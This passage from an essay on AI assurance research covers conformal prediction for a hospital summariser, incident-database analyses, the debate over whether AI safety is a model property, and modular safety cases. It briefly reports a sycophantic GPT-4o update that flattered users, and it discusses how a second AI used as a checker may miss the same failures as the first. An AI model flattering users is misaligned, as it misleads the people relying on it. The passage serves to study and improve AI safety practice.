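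The interviews give the adoption argument less support. Seven of the 16 developers mentioned unreliable methods and six mentioned missing benchmarks, but only three mentioned their own lack of technical knowledge. One complained that public benchmarks often don't match the field a project is in, which is close to the assurers' complaint. However, developers can't report neglecting a method they have never heard of, so interviews probably understate the knowledge gap. The sample is also small. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and interviewed 13 of them. They found the other five through their own contacts.

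### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a useful example for the adoption argument because it takes little computation and its error guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. The method uses labelled examples, called calibration cases, to choose a threshold that keeps errors on new cases below a target rate. In 2024 Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford adapted it to text written by language models.

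With 500 calibration cases and a 10% error target, a hospital could apply it to its summariser as follows:

1. Doctors mark every claim in 500 randomly chosen summaries as true or false.
2. A program gives each claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated runs in which the model makes the same claim.
3. Each summary gets the confidence score of its most confident false claim, or 0 if it has no false claims.
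4. The hospital sorts the 500 summary scores and takes the 451st smallest as its threshold.
5. In new summaries, the application deletes every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

With n calibration cases and a target error rate α, the position of the threshold is:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈501 × 0.9⌉ = ⌈450.9⌉ = 451

The brackets mean rounding up. If a new summary comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 501. The chance that it falls at or below the threshold is therefore at least 451/501, or just over 90%. When it does, the filter removes every false claim in the summary.

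The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the filter then has to delete many true claims to catch the false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee correctness for 80% to 90% of outputs while keeping most of the text. For a hospital, even a few deletions could be dangerous. The guarantee doesn't protect against leaving out a lung nodule, because even an empty summary contains no false claims.

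The 10% is also an average over all the sets of 500 summaries that the hospital might have drawn. With one particular set, the true error rate would typically be between about 7% and 13%. A stricter target needs more cases. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need at least 999 cases, because with only 500 the formula would select the 501st score, which doesn't exist.

The most important assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call the exact condition exchangeability, which means that putting the cases in a different order would not change their joint probability. Suppose patients on many medicines account for 10% of discharges, and half of their filtered summaries still contain a false claim, compared with 5.5% of other patients' summaries. The overall error rate is just under 10%. If the hospital opens a geriatric ward and these patients'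 share rises to 30%, the error rate becomes:

0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5.5% ≈ 19%

The error rate has nearly doubled, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Replacing the model would also invalidate the guarantee. Statisticians have developed versions of the method that reweight the calibration cases or adjust the threshold over time. The hospital can use them only if it knows how its patients have changed or keeps paying doctors to label new summaries.

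Conformal prediction has had practical uses elsewhere, such as The Washington Post's election-night estimates in 2020. Several research teams have published versions for language models since 2023, but there is little public evidence that deployers use them. Conformal prediction isn't among the 15 kinds of practice that Gao and colleagues identified in their interviews, and there seems to be no public survey of how many deployers have tried it.

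Even if hardly anyone uses the method, there could be reasons other than neglect. Changi General Hospital labelled about 100 reports in the Singapore pilot, and for that number the formula sets the threshold at the 91st smallest score. But the guarantee would not have applied, because the hospital curated the reports instead of drawing them at random.

### What incident analyses show

Analyses of past incidents should help show whether failures come from neglect or missing knowledge, but the available ones can't yet do so. Gao and colleagues sorted 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms, by kind of failure. Half involved unreliable models, 32% harmful or biased output, and 31% irresponsible or unintended use; some incidents fell into more than one category. The developers in the survey rated irresponsible use the least important of the eight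 concerns they were asked about, which suggests they underestimate it.

Gao and colleagues did not record whether a known method would have prevented each incident. Developers are well aware that models can be unreliable, yet reliability failures are common. Developers may not apply what they know, or the available methods may not work well. The data also date from January 2025, and 43% of the incidents involve computer vision, including self-driving cars, so they are a poor guide to current language models.

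The invented citations in Charlotin's database of court decisions are the best evidence of neglect, because anyone can look up a case before citing it. The infant's death at a Kenyan clinic fits neither explanation well, because the known fault was in how ordinary software displayed the model's warnings.

The sycophantic GPT-4o update could support either side. Researchers had published a warning more than a year earlier, so one could say that their work was neglected. Casper and Mindermann use the update to show that testing is limited, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a model may behave.

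In a better analysis, reviewers would check whether anyone had published a suitable method before the incident, how much it would have cost to use, and how many false alarms it would have raised. Researchers publish so many warnings that, in hindsight, a reviewer can find one for almost any failure. To reduce this bias, the reviewers could also assess similar products that had not failed, without knowing which ones had.

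An experiment would be more convincing. Gao and colleagues recommend a checklist of which current methods developers should use against each kind of failure. Researchers could give randomly chosen development teams the checklist and time to follow it. If their products still failed about as often as other teams' products, that would be strong evidence against the adoption argument. If they failed much less often, that would suggest that much of the problem lies in how companies use research.

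### Can a model be dangerous without a context?

The argument for studying models apart from the products that use them is strongest for dangerous capabilities. A hospital can test the summaries a model writes for it, but it can't find out whether that model would help somebody make a weapon, and no single deployer has a reason to pay for that test. The result also matters to everyone, whichever product contains the model.

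In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that such questions usually can't be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, where a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email itself can be ordinary, and a model asked to write it isn't shown the web page behind the link, so the model could only refuse every phishing email by refusing to write emails at all. They make a similar argument about disinformation, since someone can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards.

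They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of known malicious websites. They also want testers to measure marginal risk, meaning the harm people can do with a model beyond what they could do without it.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its deployment, so blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this modest claim. They make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and they still want red-teaming of models as an early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

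A simple calculation shows where the two positions differ. Let p be the share of requests of a certain kind that come from people with harmful aims, H the extra harm done by answering one of them, and B the benefit of answering a harmless one. If the refusals work, refusing every request of that kind is better on average when:

p · H > (1 − p) · B

Suppose one email request in 10,000 is for phishing. Refusing all of them makes sense only if one phishing email does more harm than the other 9,999 emails do good, which is unlikely. For detailed instructions on making a virus more contagious, the harm from one misuse could be so large that refusing is better even if misuse is just as rare. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about sexual images of adults. A model can't verify whether the person shown has consented, but they think refusing all such images is a worthwhile trade-off because little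 is lost by refusing.

A developer can therefore judge some capabilities without knowing the particular application, but still needs assumptions about who will ask and what else is available to them, because H is small if the same instructions are easy to find and follow elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information on pathogens was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. The 2025 trial with novices partly fits this, since access to language models did not clearly help them complete the laboratory tasks.

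Some of their other evidence is out of date. In 2024 they judged that open models that find software vulnerabilities automatically posed a low marginal risk. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models have since increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Developers have to test models to notice such a change. But faster patching, one of the main defences Casper and Mindermann recommend, happens outside the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

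Models that anyone can download are harder to fit into Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that misuse can't be addressed in the model. A user can remove the filters around such a model, so the developer's best chance to reduce misuse is before release. Casper and Mindermann describe filtering dangerous material out of the training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. If data filtering reliably prevented a model from helping with weapons but left it useful for ordinary biology, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Their view would be much more plausible if attackers could easily restore the missing knowledge or get the same help through harmless-looking questions.

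The dispute matters less to a hospital than its title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse. They exclude reliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their argument, and say that studying models makes sense there. The Oxford trial is a reason to doubt that studying models would be enough, because the models did much better alone than people did with their help.

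### Connecting work on models and applications

McDermid and colleagues call safety work on general-purpose models "upstream" and work on products in their context of use "downstream". They propose using the results of upstream work in the analysis of particular products. Engineers already have a suitable method, the hazard and operability study, which uses a list of guidewords to prompt people to think of ways a system might go wrong. Its guidewords might work for the hospital's summariser like this:

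| Guideword | Possible failure of the summariser | What research on models could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out a lung nodule | How omissions increase with the length of the input |
| Commission | Adds a diagnosis that isn't in the report | How often models fill gaps in a source |
| Too much | Buries an urgent finding among minor ones | How well models judge importance |
| Other than | Summarises another patient's report | How often models notice conflicting names or dates |

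The hospital would learn from research on models which failures to look for and when to expect them. It would still have to measure how often they occur on its own reports and judge how much harm each would do.

Traditional safety engineering could also improve work on models, particularly by drawing attention to failures with a shared cause. Suppose the summariser omits a critical finding in 1% of reports, and the hospital adds a second model to check the summaries. If the checker misses 5% of the omissions, only 0.05% of reports are left with an undetected omission. But if both models learned from similar data, they may overlook the same unusual findings. If the checker misses half of the omissions, 0.5% of reports are left with one, ten times as many. For this reason, McDermid and colleagues are sceptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI to check another.

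They would connect the two kinds of work through a modular safety case. One module would contain the argument about the general-purpose model, another would cover the model as adapted to its purpose, and others the whole system and its ethics. A supplier could provide evidence for the first module to many hospitals. If the supplier replaced the model, each hospital could check which of its own arguments depended on the old one.

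Experience in other industries suggests that this will be difficult. Car makers' standards let engineers analyse the safety of a component without knowing exactly where it will be used. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle. Analysing every possible arrangement proved more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor. McDermid and colleagues describe part of their proposal as speculative and have not tested it on a product.

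Researchers could test whether upstream results predict downstream failures by measuring several models' tendency to omit information and then comparing their failure rates in a hospital, a bank and a law firm. A similar ranking of the models everywhere would save deployers work, but if the ranking changed completely from one product to the next, the upstream measure would be of little use in a safety case.

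### How long to wait for theory

Researchers often can't say in advance what a theory will be useful for, so judging it by its immediate use would stop some valuable work. Conformal prediction was about 25 years old when researchers adapted it to language models. Inverse document frequency dates from 1972, long before anyone could have used it to check a language model's account of suspicious payments. An assurer would have had no reason to pay for either method when it was developed.

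These examples are selective, because people remember the theories that succeeded. After more than 30 years, likelihood is still not a reliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, whereas text watermarking reached a widely used product in about two years. The length of the wait is therefore a poor guide to whether a theory will eventually be useful.

The argument for patience also applies more strongly to some kinds of research than to others. A theorem doesn't go out of date when a company retires a model, and a good method can be applied to the next one. But a benchmark score for a particular model loses most of its value within a year or two, so if it doesn't help an assurer now, it probably never will, though the benchmark itself may still be useful.

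Research teams can limit how long they pursue a method by comparing it with a simple alternative on a practical task, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with sparse autoencoders.

Researchers could test the more general claim that the benefits of theory arrive late by taking a random sample of theoretical and applied papers from about 2005 and tracing which of them led to methods in use today. They would need to compare total benefit with cost, not just count successes, because one method that everybody uses can justify the money spent on hundreds of failures. If the theoretical papers had produced less total benefit for their cost than the applied ones even after 20 years, it would be hard to defend the present balance of research by asking assurers to wait.
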